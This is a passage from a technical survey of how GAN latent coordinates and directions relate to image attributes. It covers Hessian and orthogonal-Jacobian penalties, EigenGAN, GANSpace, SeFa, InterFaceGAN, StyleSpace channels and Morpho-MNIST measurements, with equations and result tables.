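Peebles and colleagues measured interactions between coordinates without computing the whole matrix. With two coordinates, $v = (1, 1)$ gives $v^{\top}Hv = H_{11} + H_{22} + 2H_{12}$, and $v = (1, -1)$ gives $H_{11} + H_{22} - 2H_{12}$. These values have variance $4H_{12}^2$, which depends only on the interaction. During training, they typically drew two random vectors of 1s and −1s, and estimated $v^{\top}Hv$ for each by running the generator at $z - 0.1v$, $z$ and $z + 0.1v$.

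One test of the penalty used ProGAN, an established image generator, with 12 latent coordinates. One dataset, Edges+Shoes, mixed 50,000 photographs of shoes with 50,000 line drawings of shoes. After fine-tuning with the penalty, ProGAN produced drawings when coordinate 6 was below zero and photographs when it was above zero. In the original ProGAN, changing the same coordinate switched between drawings and photographs at inconsistent values, and sometimes not at all. In the fine-tuned version, raising the coordinate further above zero also changed the shoe's style and colour.

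The penalty reduced interactions between coordinates. On Edges+Shoes, the largest entry of a pixel's Hessian lay on the diagonal 81 per cent of the time after fine-tuning, up from 66 per cent. Perceptual path length, which measures how much the image changes for a tiny latent step, fell from 1,810 to 554. This means the generator became smoother, but it does not show that its coordinates match attributes. Image quality was worse, with an FID of 17.3 against 10.8 for a ProGAN trained for equally long without the penalty.

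Driving this loss to zero would not be ideal for a generator of digits. If the off-diagonal entries were zero for every pixel and every latent vector, each image would be a sum of separate pictures, one per coordinate. Thickness and slant don't combine that way, because the pixels that brighten as a stroke thickens depend on how far the stroke leans. Even a generator with perfect thickness and slant coordinates would therefore be penalised if the loss were computed on pixels. Peebles and colleagues instead applied the penalty to intermediate layers of the network, where attributes may combine more simply.

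### Orthogonal Jacobian regularisation

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation*, penalised overlap between the changes themselves. Their method, OroJaR, adds up the squared inner products of different Jacobian columns:

$$\mathcal{L}_J = \sum_{d} \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} \left( \frac{\partial G_d}{\partial z_i}^{\top} \frac{\partial G_d}{\partial z_j} \right)^2$$

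$G_d$ is the output of layer $d$. In the two-pixel example, the loss is $4^2 + 4^2 = 32$ before the rotation and 0 after it. Training again estimates the loss with random vectors of 1s and −1s. Raising both coordinates by one unit gives a change of squared size 18, while raising one and lowering the other gives 2. If the two coordinates' changes were orthogonal, both values would be 10, so the variance of these values measures the overlap.

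Two changes to an image can be orthogonal even if they affect the same pixels. Thickening an upright stroke brightens the pixels on both sides of it. Tilting the stroke brightens one side and darkens the other, so the products of the two changes at each pixel largely cancel when summed. Wei and colleagues argue that treating the image as a whole makes OroJaR better than the Hessian Penalty at separating shape, size and rotation, which change many pixels together.

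They also argue that OroJaR indirectly makes the Hessian diagonal, but this is not true in general. The table compares three ways coordinates $a$ and $b$ could set a ball's position $(x, y)$.

| Position of the ball | Hessian Penalty | OroJaR loss |
|---|---|---|
| $x = 2a,\; y = b$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x = 2a + b,\; y = a + 2b$ | 0 | 32 |
| $x = a\cos b,\; y = a\sin b$ | above 0 | 0 |

A generator can satisfy either penalty's condition without satisfying the other's. The Hessian Penalty cannot detect the mixture in the middle row, because the second derivatives of a linear function are all zero. OroJaR detects the mixture, but it does not penalise distance and angle (bottom row), just as it does not penalise horizontal and vertical position.

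Wei and colleagues compared the methods on Edges+Shoes and on two synthetic datasets from Peebles and colleagues. CLEVR-Simple has one object that varies in colour, shape and position, for a total of four attributes. CLEVR-Complex has two objects that also vary in size, for a total of ten. The main score is VPGAN's variation predictability, which needs no labels and measures how often a network correctly identifies which coordinate changed. Each cell gives this score in per cent, followed by the FID.

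| Method | Edges+Shoes | CLEVR-Simple | CLEVR-Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 15.5 / 10.8 | 27.2 / 3.8 | 25.5 / 5.5 |
| InfoGAN | 15.6 / 10.4 | 28.7 / 2.9 | 27.9 / 4.2 |
| Hessian Penalty | 28.6 / 17.3 | 71.3 / 6.1 | 42.9 / 7.1 |
| OroJaR | 32.3 / 16.1 | 76.9 / 4.9 | 48.8 / 10.7 |

Both penalties improved greatly on ProGAN and InfoGAN but reduced image quality somewhat. OroJaR's lead over the Hessian Penalty is much smaller, and without results from repeated seeds it is hard to know how much of that lead would remain after retraining. On dSprites, an ordinary GAN scored 30.9 and OroJaR scored 54.7. Directions computed from a trained GAN, without retraining it, scored 48.6, so most of the gain on dSprites may not require a penalty during training.

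### Shrinking a coordinate instead of separating it

A coordinate that changes nothing satisfies both penalties. This can be useful when a generator has more coordinates than the data has attributes. On CLEVR-Simple, six of the 12 coordinates had almost no effect with the Hessian Penalty. On a dataset where the images differed only in a red cube's position along a line, all but one of the coordinates had little or no effect.

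Inactive coordinates also make the scores harder to interpret. Wei and colleagues report that OroJaR left five of the 12 coordinates active on CLEVR-Simple. If the other seven had no effect at all, a network trained to identify which coordinate had changed could only guess among those seven, and its accuracy over all 12 could not exceed 50 per cent. The reported score is 76.9 per cent. Either the test left out the inactive coordinates, or they still cause changes that a network can detect but a person looking at a traversal would miss.

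Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence*, call a related problem "false orthogonality". Suppose the generator in the two-pixel example shrinks the effect of $z_2$ to a tenth. The angle between the two changes stays the same, but their inner product falls from 4 to 0.4 and the OroJaR loss from 32 to 0.32. Timilsina and colleagues divide the squared inner product by the squared sizes of both changes. The result is 0.64 before and after the shrinking, so shrinking the effect doesn't lower the penalty.

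Timilsina and colleagues also aim for less than one attribute per coordinate. They divide the latent vector into a content block, which different collections of images share, and a style block for each collection. Their penalty requires only that image changes caused by content be orthogonal to those caused by style. In one test, they coloured the digits in one copy of MNIST and the backgrounds in another, with colours that depended partly on the digit. The GAN trained with the penalty could change the digit and keep the colour, whereas the colours were inconsistent without it. They proved that, under their assumptions, the method recovers each block up to an invertible function. Such a function can mix the coordinates within a block, so changing one style coordinate could still change several attributes.

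### EigenGAN: separate coordinates in every layer

He, Kan and Shan (2021), in *EigenGAN*, built the separation into the architecture. Each layer $\ell$ of the generator has its own short latent vector $z_\ell$ and adds to its internal features the quantity

$$\phi_\ell = U_\ell L_\ell z_\ell + \mu_\ell.$$

The columns of $U_\ell$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1, one per coordinate. $L_\ell$ is a diagonal matrix that sets how strongly each coordinate acts, and $\mu_\ell$ is a constant. The face generator has six layers with six coordinates each, and a separate noise vector supplies the remaining variation.

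This design makes it harder to rotate the coordinates without a detectable change. If the six strengths in a layer all differ and the later layers stay fixed, rotating $z_\ell$ cannot give the same distribution of $\phi_\ell$ while keeping the columns of $U_\ell$ perpendicular. He and colleagues proved that a linear, one-layer version fitted by maximum likelihood recovers the directions that PCA finds. The design therefore favours the directions of greatest variation in each layer, which need not correspond to attributes people recognise.

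On CelebA, layers near the image learned simple properties such as hue and hair colour, and earlier layers learned pose, face shape and gender. He and colleagues checked the names by using a classifier to estimate how much of the information about a labelled attribute each coordinate carried. The figures were 57 per cent for gender, 55 for smiling, 38 for black hair and 33 for glasses. The gender coordinate also carried 14 per cent of the information about glasses. These estimates used coordinate values spread evenly between −4.5 and 4.5, and more than half of that range lies outside the usual −2 to 2.

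Some coordinates controlled more than one attribute. One added facial hair at one end of its range and a hat at the other, and another changed both the side of the hair and the texture of the background. Gender and pose had separate coordinates in some training runs and shared one in others, and some runs had no coordinate for glasses.

### Orthogonal changes that nobody would name

Enforcing orthogonality can even break an existing match between coordinates and attributes. Suppose the left pixel in the two-pixel example lies at the soft edge of a pen stroke and the right pixel at its centre. Increasing $z_1$ thickens the stroke, which mostly brightens the edge, and increasing $z_2$ brightens the ink, which mostly brightens the centre. Each coordinate already controls one recognisable attribute, yet the OroJaR loss is 32. The rotation that reduces the loss to 0 produces one coordinate that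 thickens the stroke and brightens the ink, and another that thickens the stroke while dimming the ink. The same can happen whenever two attributes change the same pixels in similar ways.

Ramesh and colleagues found that several eigenvectors of a β-VAE trained on faces lined up with coordinate axes without any extra penalty. But when they inspected the traversals, closer alignment did not reliably mean that a coordinate controlled a separate attribute.

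Of the three versions of Ramesh and colleagues' face GAN, the one with the most disentangled coordinates had a penalty too weak to align all the eigenvectors it targeted. They described 19 of its coordinates, 11 with a single attribute, such as "jawline" or "smiling", and eight with a combination, such as "gender, bangs, and smiling". In a version with a stronger penalty, three coordinates all changed how dark the hair was.

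In CLEVR-Complex, the colours of two objects vary independently, but after training with the Hessian Penalty, one coordinate recoloured both. OroJaR would not necessarily prevent this. Recolouring the left object and recolouring the right one affect different pixels, so the two changes are orthogonal. If they are also equally large, recolouring both objects the same way is orthogonal to recolouring them in opposite ways, so OroJaR's loss is the same for both pairs of changes.

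A generator can have a high predictability score even if one of its coordinates changes several attributes at once. When Wei and colleagues trained a generator with only three coordinates on the four attributes of CLEVR-Simple, OroJaR scored 90.7, its best result on any dataset, but one coordinate changed shape and colour together. A network can easily learn to recognise that combination, even though a person would call it two attributes.

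Simon and colleagues take the opposite view in their 2026 paper, which treats orthogonal influence as part of what defines a concept. But they show that orthogonality is not enough by itself. If a generator copies its latent vector into the pixels, its coordinates change the image in orthogonal directions, and it can produce any distribution of images if the coordinates may depend on one another. Each coordinate then controls one pixel, which people would hardly recognise as an attribute. The paper's theorems exclude such cases by placing conditions on the distribution of the factors.

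Simon and colleagues present their theory as a justification for orthogonality penalties in GANs. The theory concerns changes in the final image, but OroJaR worked best when applied to earlier layers. On dSprites, penalising only the last of the five layers tested raised the predictability score from 30.9 to 35.0, while penalising only the first raised it to 47.6. Penalising the first four layers together gave the best score, 54.7, and adding the fifth lowered it to 52.3.

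## Directions found in GANs that are already trained

Penalties on image changes require extra training and often reduce image quality somewhat. Other researchers leave a trained generator unchanged and search for latent directions that each change one attribute. Most of these searches reveal little about single coordinates, but two results are directly relevant. One comes from using human ratings to compare raw coordinates with computed directions. The other comes from searching the individual channels of an internal layer of StyleGAN, a widely used generator of photographs.

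### GANSpace: principal components of an intermediate vector

In StyleGAN, an eight-layer network $M$ turns $z$ into an intermediate vector of 512 numbers, $w = M(z)$, and all the layers that generate the image receive $w$ instead of $z$. The coordinates of $z$ are independent and have equal variance, but $M$ can stretch and bend their distribution, so $w$ may vary much more in some directions than in others.

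Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, used this unevenness to find controls. For StyleGAN, their method works as follows:

1. Draw a million latent vectors $z$ from the prior.
2. Pass each one through $M$ to get a million vectors $w$.
3. Run PCA on these vectors. This gives perpendicular directions $v_0, v_1, \ldots$, ordered by how much $w$ varies along each.
4. Take the $w$ of an image and add a multiple of one component: $w' = w + x\,v_k$.
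5. Feed $w'$ to a chosen range of layers and the original $w$ to the others.

Running PCA on $z$ itself would be pointless. For a standard Gaussian, the variance along any unit vector $n$ is $n^{\top} I\, n = 1$, so no direction stands out. PCA would still return an ordered list of components, but the order would change from sample to sample. The variance of the intermediate vectors is spread much less evenly across directions. In StyleGAN2 trained on faces, the first 100 of the 512 components hold 85 per cent of the variance, compared with about 20 per cent if all components varied equally.

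BigGAN has no intermediate vector, so Härkönen and colleagues ran PCA on the output of its first linear layer. A component of that output is not yet a change to $z$, and they used regression to carry it back. They drew new latent vectors $z_j$, measured how far the features of each one lay along component $k$, and called this position $x_j$. The latent direction $u_k$ is the one that best predicts $z_j$ from $x_j$:

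$$u_k = \arg\min_u \sum_j \|u\,x_j - z_j\|^2 = \frac{\sum_j x_j z_j}{\sum_j x_j^2}$$

The direction $u_k$ is a weighted sum of latent vectors. Vectors whose features lie far along the component get positive weights, those on the other side get negative weights, and variation unrelated to the component tends to cancel out. An edit replaces $z$ with $z + x\,u_k$.

### What the components changed and how they got their names

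In every generator that Härkönen and colleagues examined, only about the first 20 principal components made large changes to viewpoint and layout. Later ones changed appearance and detail. On faces, component 0 changed mainly gender expression, but component 1 changed both head rotation and gender expression. Applying component 1 only to the first three layers turned the head with less change in gender expression. Component 4 changed lighting, age and hairstyle, but applying it only to later layers changed mainly the lighting. Much of the separation between attributes therefore came from choosing the layers rather than from PCA.

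The components had no names, so Härkönen and colleagues built an interface in which a user picks the first and last layer to edit, moves a slider for each component, watches the image change and types in a name. "Wrinkles" is component 20 applied at layer 6, and "baldness" is component 21 applied at layers 2 to 4. A face generator with 18 layers has 171 ranges of consecutive layers, so 512 components give more than 87,000 possible edits. With that many to search, a user could find dozens that each change a single attribute even if nearly all the others change several at once.

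The effect of some edits also depends on the starting image. The wrinkles edit ages adults but does almost nothing to a child's face, and the lipstick edit has little or no effect on faces that look male. Other edits change more than the intended attribute, probably because the attributes appeared together in the training photographs. Making a car sportier tends to put it on an open road, and turning a dog often opens its mouth.

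Härkönen and colleagues compared components with random directions in a generator of cat images. They split the 512 components into the first eight and the remaining 504. When they fixed the first eight and randomised the rest, the pose stayed roughly constant while the cat and background changed. Randomising only the first eight changed the pose and kept the appearance. When they used eight random directions instead of the first eight components, fixing those directions left almost everything free to change, and randomising them changed almost nothing.

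The second half of that contrast is unsurprising, because eight random directions out of 512 account on average for only 1.6 per cent of the variance. The separation of pose from appearance is better evidence for PCA, since large variance alone would not produce it. But this evidence concerns groups of components rather than single ones, and the comparison relied on looking at the images.

Ratings of BigGAN's coordinates contradict a further claim by Härkönen and colleagues, that the coordinate axes of $z$ are in general equivalent to random directions. They based this claim on the prior being isotropic, meaning the same in every direction, but a generator can still respond differently to different directions.

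### Entangled components and a different decomposition

Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, found that GANSpace's edits were of high quality but could be highly entangled. They blamed PCA, because age or head pose need not lie along a direction of large variance. They replaced it with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the data vary independently. These directions need not be perpendicular in the original space.

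When Palaev and colleagues raised the number of independent components from 20 to 100 on StyleGAN2, edits became noticeably more disentangled. ICA also produced edits for weight, brightness and background that they had not found with PCA. On a lightweight GAN, extra components improved the results only slightly. They concluded that ICA depends on choosing the number of components carefully and on whether the generator's features have independent components.

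They judged disentanglement by eye. Their numerical measure was the FID between 1,000 generated images and the same images after a random edit. For StyleGAN2, with steps of up to 3 in either direction, the FID was 25.3 with PCA, 25.5 with 20 independent components and 20.1 with 100. A lower FID means that the edited images as a group look more like the originals, so an edit that changed nothing would get a perfect score. The drop to 20.1 might therefore reflect cleaner edits or just weaker ones.

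There is also a reason to expect limited gains from ICA. It can identify directions only if at most one of the independent components is Gaussian. Härkönen and colleagues found that the principal coordinates of $w$ were already nearly independent and that their distribution was only slightly distorted from a Gaussian. ICA must rely on those small distortions to identify directions.

Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) give better evidence that GANSpace's edits are entangled in *StyleSpace Analysis*. They matched the strength of edits to gender, grey hair and lipstick, then used classifiers to measure how much each edit also changed other attributes. GANSpace's edits changed other attributes more than edits to single internal channels did. For example, its lipstick edit also altered the lightness of the face, and its grey-hair edit made the face look older.

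### Learning directions that a network can tell apart

Voynov and Babenko searched for directions whose effects are easy to distinguish, whatever their variance. They store $K$ directions as the columns $a_1, \ldots, a_K$ of a matrix $A$ and train it together with a second network, the reconstructor:

1. Draw a latent vector $z$, the number $k$ of a direction and a step size $\varepsilon$ between −6 and 6.
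2. Generate two images, $G(z)$ and $G(z + \varepsilon a_k)$.
3. Give both images to the reconstructor, which guesses the direction and the step size.
4. Adjust both $A$ and the reconstructor to reduce the errors. The generator stays fixed.

The loss is $L_{cl}(k, \hat{k}) + 0.25\,|\varepsilon - \hat{\varepsilon}|$, where the first term penalises wrong guesses of the direction. If two directions each thicken strokes and tilt digits, the reconstructor will often confuse them. Training can reduce this confusion by turning one direction towards thickness and the other towards slant.

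Without the second term, some directions turned every digit into the same fixed picture. Such a direction is easy to recognise but useless for controlling the image. Very long columns had the same effect, so Voynov and Babenko kept every column at length 1.

One experiment learned 64 directions in an MNIST generator with 128 latent coordinates. Each direction began as a single coordinate because training started from the identity matrix. A published series of images shows how one direction changed during training. At first, moving along it changed the digit itself as well as other properties. Over 100,000 training steps, the effect narrowed to stroke thickness. The generator stayed fixed, so thickness was controllable from the beginning, but not through that coordinate.

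They then compared learned directions with coordinates and with random directions on four generators, training the reconstructor separately for each set of directions. The first figure in each cell is the reconstructor's accuracy, and the second is the average mark from the eleven assessors.

| Directions | MNIST | Anime faces | CelebA faces | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.46 / 0.06 | 0.85 / 0.00 | 0.60 / 0.29 | 0.76 / 0.19 |
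| Single coordinates | 0.48 / 0.00 | 0.89 / 0.00 | 0.82 / 0.22 | 0.66 / 0.66 |
| Learned | 0.88 / 0.47 | 0.99 / 0.26 | 0.90 / 0.30 | 0.85 / 0.69 |

On MNIST, coordinates did no better than random directions, as the rotation argument would suggest. Their average score rounds to 0.00, so if the assessors rated 64 coordinates, at most three of the 704 marks were positive. The wide traversals may have made some coordinates look worse, but the learned directions were traversed over the same range and still did far better.

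An automatic test gave the same ranking. A classifier learns to tell images shifted forwards along a direction from images shifted backwards, then sorts real digits into those two groups. A new classifier learns from the sorted digits, and its accuracy on the shifted images is the score. A direction should score well if it changes something that also varies among real digits. On MNIST, coordinates and random directions both averaged 0.87, and learned directions averaged 0.95.

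On CelebA, learned directions were hardly more interpretable than random ones (0.30 against 0.29), even though the reconstructor distinguished the learned ones much better. On anime faces, the reconstructor's accuracy reached 0.99, but only 26 per cent of the marks were positive. An effect that a network easily recognises need not be a single attribute, as with OroJaR's coordinate for shape and colour.

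BigGAN's coordinates did far better than random directions and almost as well as learned ones. Voynov and Babenko do not explain why, but the kinds of change may be a clue. Of the interpretable coordinates, 45 per cent changed colour, 38 per cent texture and 17 per cent geometry. The interpretable random directions mostly changed geometry, always by zooming. Coordinates would tend to affect colour and texture if many of them entered the network only at later layers. Some versions of BigGAN do divide the latent vector among layers in this way.

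Learned directions in BigGAN covered geometry much better, at 45 per cent. One of them turned the background white, but it blanked entire pictures of coral reefs, which have no clear foreground object.

The number of interpretable directions can overstate the number of distinct attributes. The method found about 8, 19, 30 and 59 interpretable directions on MNIST with $K$ set to 16, 32, 64 and 128. Handwritten digits hardly have 59 separate nameable attributes, and Voynov and Babenko note that large values of $K$ often produce duplicates.

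### Directions from weights and from labels

Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, found directions without generating any images. Their method, SeFa, uses only the generator's first weight matrix, $A$. A step $n$ changes that layer's output by $An$, so they look for the steps of length 1 that maximise $\|An\|^2$. These are the leading eigenvectors of $A^{\top}A$. The calculation resembles the one for Jacobian eigenvectors, but it covers only one layer, so it gives the same directions for every image. It takes less than a second. For StyleGAN, $A$ comes from the layer that converts $w$ into settings for the drawing layers, and a researcher can stack the matrices of several such layers.

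SeFa is closely related to GANSpace. *OptGAN* (2022) describes SeFa as approximately PCA on the weights, whereas GANSpace performs PCA on sampled vectors. The two should agree for BigGAN's first layer if that layer is exactly linear and $z$ is a standard Gaussian. The layer's output then varies most along the directions that $A$ stretches most, and GANSpace's regression step recovers the leading eigenvectors of $A^{\top}A$ up to scale. With StyleGAN, the two can differ because GANSpace finds the directions in which $w$ varies most, while SeFa finds those that most change the next layer's output.

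On StyleGAN faces, people judged that SeFa changed the intended attribute better than GANSpace in 59 per cent of comparisons. But in another face generator, SeFa failed to find a direction for eyeglasses. The closest it found was the direction for gender, which raised a classifier's gender score by 0.55 and its age score by 0.46, but its eyeglasses score by only 0.09. Shen and Zhou explain that SeFa looks for large changes, and glasses are too small a variation. GANSpace also favours large changes, so an attribute missing from its first components may still have a direction of its own.

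Labels make it possible to search for a direction that controls a particular attribute. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2019) describes a method called InterFaceGAN, in which a classifier scores 500,000 generated faces for an attribute such as smiling. The researchers take the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces, and use 70 per cent of them to fit a flat boundary between the two groups of latent vectors. They then edit the attribute by moving a latent vector perpendicular to the boundary. For five attributes, the boundaries were at least 95 per cent accurate on clear cases not used in the fitting, and between 75 and 90 per cent accurate on the full set of faces.

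Some of the resulting directions overlapped. The cosine of the angle between the gender and eyeglasses directions was 0.52, where 0 would mean perpendicular. Adding glasses therefore also tended to make a face look older and more male. To separate two attributes, Shen and colleagues subtracted the shared part:

$$n_1' = n_1 - (n_1^{\top} n_2)\,n_2$$

Since $n_1'$ is perpendicular to $n_2$, moving along it should leave the second attribute's score unchanged. This worked for $z$ but not for StyleGAN's $w$. In $w$, moving along the age direction also added glasses, but that direction was already almost perpendicular to the eyeglasses direction, so the subtraction barely changed it.

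The overlap partly reflects the photographs, in which older men wear glasses more often. In the generated faces, gender and eyeglasses had a correlation of 0.47. In any GAN with an ordinary prior, the coordinates are drawn independently, so two attributes would be independent if no coordinate affected both. A generator that reproduces the correlation must therefore have at least one coordinate that affects both attributes, which limits how well single coordinates can match single attributes.

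In *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models* (2021), Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues compared several of these methods on images with known attributes. They trained StyleGAN2 without a disentanglement penalty, computed ten directions with each method, and trained an encoder to read an image's position along each direction. The table gives the average mutual information gap.

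| Directions from | Cars3D | 3D Shapes | MPI3D | Isaac3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANSpace | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| SeFa | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Jacobian of deeper layers | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Voynov and Babenko | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

No method was best throughout. On Isaac3D, SeFa's directions beat two versions of a StyleGAN trained with InfoGAN's reward for readable codes, which scored 0.33 and 0.40. Khrulkov and colleagues suggest that such rewards may therefore be unnecessary. The limit of ten directions may have lowered the scores of Voynov and Babenko's method, which does not rank its directions and so offers no simple way to choose the best ten from a larger set. The experiment did not test ten raw coordinates of $w$, so it is unclear how much any of the searches improved on them.

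### What a direction implies about the coordinates

A direction that people can name shows that the attribute is controllable. It does not show that any coordinate carries the attribute, because these searches work equally well wherever it lies. Take SeFa and the rotated generator $G_R(z) = G(Rz)$. Its first weight matrix is $AR$, and

$$(AR)^{\top}(AR) = R^{\top}(A^{\top}A)R.$$

If $n$ is an eigenvector of $A^{\top}A$, then $R^{\top}n$ is an eigenvector of this matrix. Moving along it gives $G_R(z + sR^{\top}n) = G(Rz + sn)$, the same traversal as $n$ gives in the original generator. SeFa would therefore find the same thickness control whether thickness depended on coordinate 5 alone or on all 128 coordinates. InterFaceGAN's boundaries rotate with the latent vectors in the same way.

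More than one direction may also control the same attribute. Suppose that in a digit generator $z_1$ changes only thickness, $z_2$ changes only slant, and $z_3$ changes something too faint to notice. Raising $z_1$ alone and raising $z_1$ and $z_3$ together would both thicken the strokes, and a viewer could not tell the two directions apart. This would explain some of the duplicates in Voynov and Babenko's experiment. Härkönen and colleagues likewise found that several components could produce similar effects.

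A researcher could check whether a direction in $z$ is close to a single coordinate by looking at the entries of $n$. If $n$ has length 1 and its largest entry is 0.99, the direction is nearly a coordinate. If the largest entry is 0.7, it is not close, because the other entries have a combined length of 0.71. This check does not work for directions in $w$, because $M$ is nonlinear. A straight line in $w$ generally corresponds to a curve in $z$, and the curve's shape may differ for every image.

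### Curved paths

Even within one latent space, a straight direction may be too rigid. Tzelepis, Tzimiropoulos and Patras (2022), in *WarpedGANSpace*, let the direction depend on the current latent vector. Each path follows the slope of a learned function made of Gaussian bumps:

$$f(z) = \sum_i \alpha_i \exp\!\left(-\gamma_i \|z - s_i\|^2\right), \qquad z \leftarrow z + \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla f(z)}{\|\nabla f(z)\|}$$

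The bumps' centres $s_i$, heights $\alpha_i$ and widths (set by $\gamma_i$) determine how the path bends. Very wide bumps in pairs of opposite sign give almost straight paths. Training uses the same kind of reconstructor as Voynov and Babenko's method.

On MNIST, the reconstructor identified the path 98.4 per cent of the time, compared with 88.0 per cent for straight learned directions. Tzelepis and colleagues did not ask people to rate the paths, so it is unclear whether the changes to the digits became easier to name. On CelebA faces, they used classifiers to measure the effects. Over the same latent distance, their path turned the head 44 degrees, compared with 19 degrees for Voynov and Babenko's method and 18 for GANSpace.

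The gain in separation was smaller. For each path, the researchers calculated the correlation between the distance travelled and the path's effect on each attribute, then rescaled the correlations to add up to 1. Smiling's share was 0.61 on the curved path for smiling, compared with 0.57 and 0.55 on the two straight alternatives. Curved paths therefore seem to extend the range of an edit more than they separate the edited attribute from others. They are also further from single-coordinate control, because the mix of coordinates changes along the path.

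### Single channels inside StyleGAN

Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman found many single numbers that each control one attribute, but these are style channels, not inputs to the GAN. Each drawing layer of StyleGAN2 computes a list of style channels from $w$. A generator of 1,024-by-1,024 images has 9,088 of them. Of these, 6,048 each set the strength of one feature map, a grid showing where some pattern occurs, and the other 3,040 affect the conversion to colour.

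Wu and colleagues compared the three stages using classifiers for 31 facial attributes. In the table, disentanglement measures the extent to which each number captures at most one attribute, and completeness measures the extent to which each attribute depends on at most one number. Both have a maximum of 1.

| Stage | Numbers per image | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent vector $z$ | 512 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
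| Intermediate vector $w$ | 512 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Style channels | 9,088 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

To find channels with local effects, they next computed which pixels respond to each channel in 1,000 generated faces and compared the result with a map of the hair, mouth, ears and other regions. Of the 6,048 feature-map channels, 1,871 (31 per cent) acted consistently on one region. Separate channels controlled whether an ear was visible, its shape and the presence of an earring. The proportion was lower in the generators for cars (15 per cent) and bedrooms (8 per cent). Some local channels had no effect that people could name.

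To find channels for a given attribute, "StyleSpace Analysis" compared the average style channels of faces that had it with those of all faces, then examined the 30 channels that differed most consistently. For 16 of the 26 attributes tested, including gender and grey hair, at least one channel controlled the attribute by itself. No single channel cleanly controlled any of the other ten, such as "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". These attributes involve many parts of a face, so changing one feature map may not be enough.

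Single coordinates of $w$ were usually entangled. Wu and colleagues attribute this to each coordinate affecting the style of entire layers, whereas a style channel affects one feature map. The rotation argument for $z$ does not apply to style channels, because the architecture fixes their axes. The nonlinear step between layers treats each feature map separately, so a rotation that mixed the channels would generally change the images, and adjusting the next layer's weights could not undo the change.

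But style channels do not normally vary alone. The generator computes all 9,088 channels from the 512 numbers in $w$, so changing just one usually creates a combination that no $w$ would produce. The edit shows how that part of the network can change an image, but not how the attribute varies when someone changes a coordinate of $z$. Wu and colleagues had a related problem when they fitted style channels directly to real photographs. The fits were closer than those obtained through $w$, but editing them produced more unnatural artefacts.

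### Direction-finding in 2025 and 2026

Recent work applies these searches to new kinds of image. *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions* (2025) looks for style channels that open and close a monkey's mouth and eyes. It compares the channels of faces making the movement with those of neutral faces, whereas Wu and colleagues compared examples with the average of all faces. Comparing with neutral faces gave better controls. *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering* (2026) examines whether a StyleGAN2 trained without labels develops interpretable dimensions for the appearance of materials, such as gloss.

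In *LatentGandr*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) question the use of one set of principal components for a whole latent space. A component computed from all the vectors may fit their curved distribution poorly, and moving along it can lead to vectors unlike any the generator normally receives. Their system divides the space into neighbourhoods and runs PCA separately in each. They compared it with GANSlider, whose sliders control global components, by asking people to recreate a target image. Li, Li and colleagues report that local components gave users more control and made them less likely to choose vectors far from the usual distribution. However, a slider keeps its meaning only within one neighbourhood, which is a weaker property than having the same effect on every image.

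*Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (2025) applies PCA to different models, which have encoders. GANSpace uses the components with the most variance, but this method encodes images that share one attribute and differ in the others, then takes the component with the least variance as that attribute's direction. This avoids the bias towards large changes that made SeFa miss eyeglasses, but it requires images with labelled attributes.

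According to *Unfolding Generative Flows with Koopman Operators* (2025), researchers looked for directions in GANs because the latent space has no explicit structure, and the same question arose with the rise of diffusion and flow models, which turn noise into an image gradually. For diffusion models, *DiffEx* (2025) learns distinct directions in the output of an encoder attached to the model, then keeps those that most change a classifier's decision about microscope images of cells. A person still has to look at the altered cells to work out what each direction means.

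## Measuring what each coordinate changes

People usually name a coordinate or direction by looking at pictures, but a program can measure the thickness, slant and size of handwritten digits. Castro and colleagues used such measurements on three small InfoGANs. In one trained on ordinary MNIST, a single code controlled most of the slant, but no code stood out for thickness. A thickness code appeared in another model, which had an extra code and was trained on images with exaggerated differences in thickness. The closest equivalent for Fashion-MNIST is a much cruder test, which recorded how each coordinate changes the garment class that a classifier assigns.

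### How Morpho-MNIST measures a digit

Strokes in a 28-by-28 image are only a few pixels wide, so measuring them directly would give coarse results. Castro and colleagues prepare each digit first:

1. Enlarge the image four times, to 112 by 112 pixels.
2. Make every pixel black or white, with the threshold at half the image's brightness range so that thin or faint digits survive.
3. For each pixel inside the digit, compute the distance to the nearest edge.
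4. Find the skeleton, the line of pixels equally far from two or more points on the edge. It runs along the middle of the stroke.

Thickness is twice the average distance from the skeleton to the edge. A stroke 3 pixels wide in the original is 12 wide after enlargement, so its skeleton lies 6 pixels from either edge and its thickness is 12 enlarged pixels, or 3 original ones. Length is the sum of the distances between neighbouring skeleton pixels. A diagonal step counts as 1.41 and a straight step as 1, so tilting a line changes its measured length much less than if the program counted pixels.

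Slant comes from the way brightness shifts sideways from row to row:

$$\alpha = \arctan\!\left(-\frac{S_{12}}{S_{22}}\right), \qquad S_{12} = \sum_{i,j} x_{ij}(i-\bar\imath)(j-\bar\jmath), \qquad S_{22} = \sum_{i,j} x_{ij}(j-\bar\jmath)^2$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the brightness of the pixel in column $i$ and row $j$, with rows numbered from the top, and $(\bar\imath, \bar\jmath)$ is the digit's centre of gravity. For example, three equally bright pixels in rows 10, 14 and 18, at columns 15, 14 and 13, have their centre at column 14 and row 14, so $S_{12} = -4 + 0 - 4 = -8$ and $S_{22} = 16 + 0 + 16 = 32$. The slant is $\arctan(0.25)$, or 14 degrees to the right.

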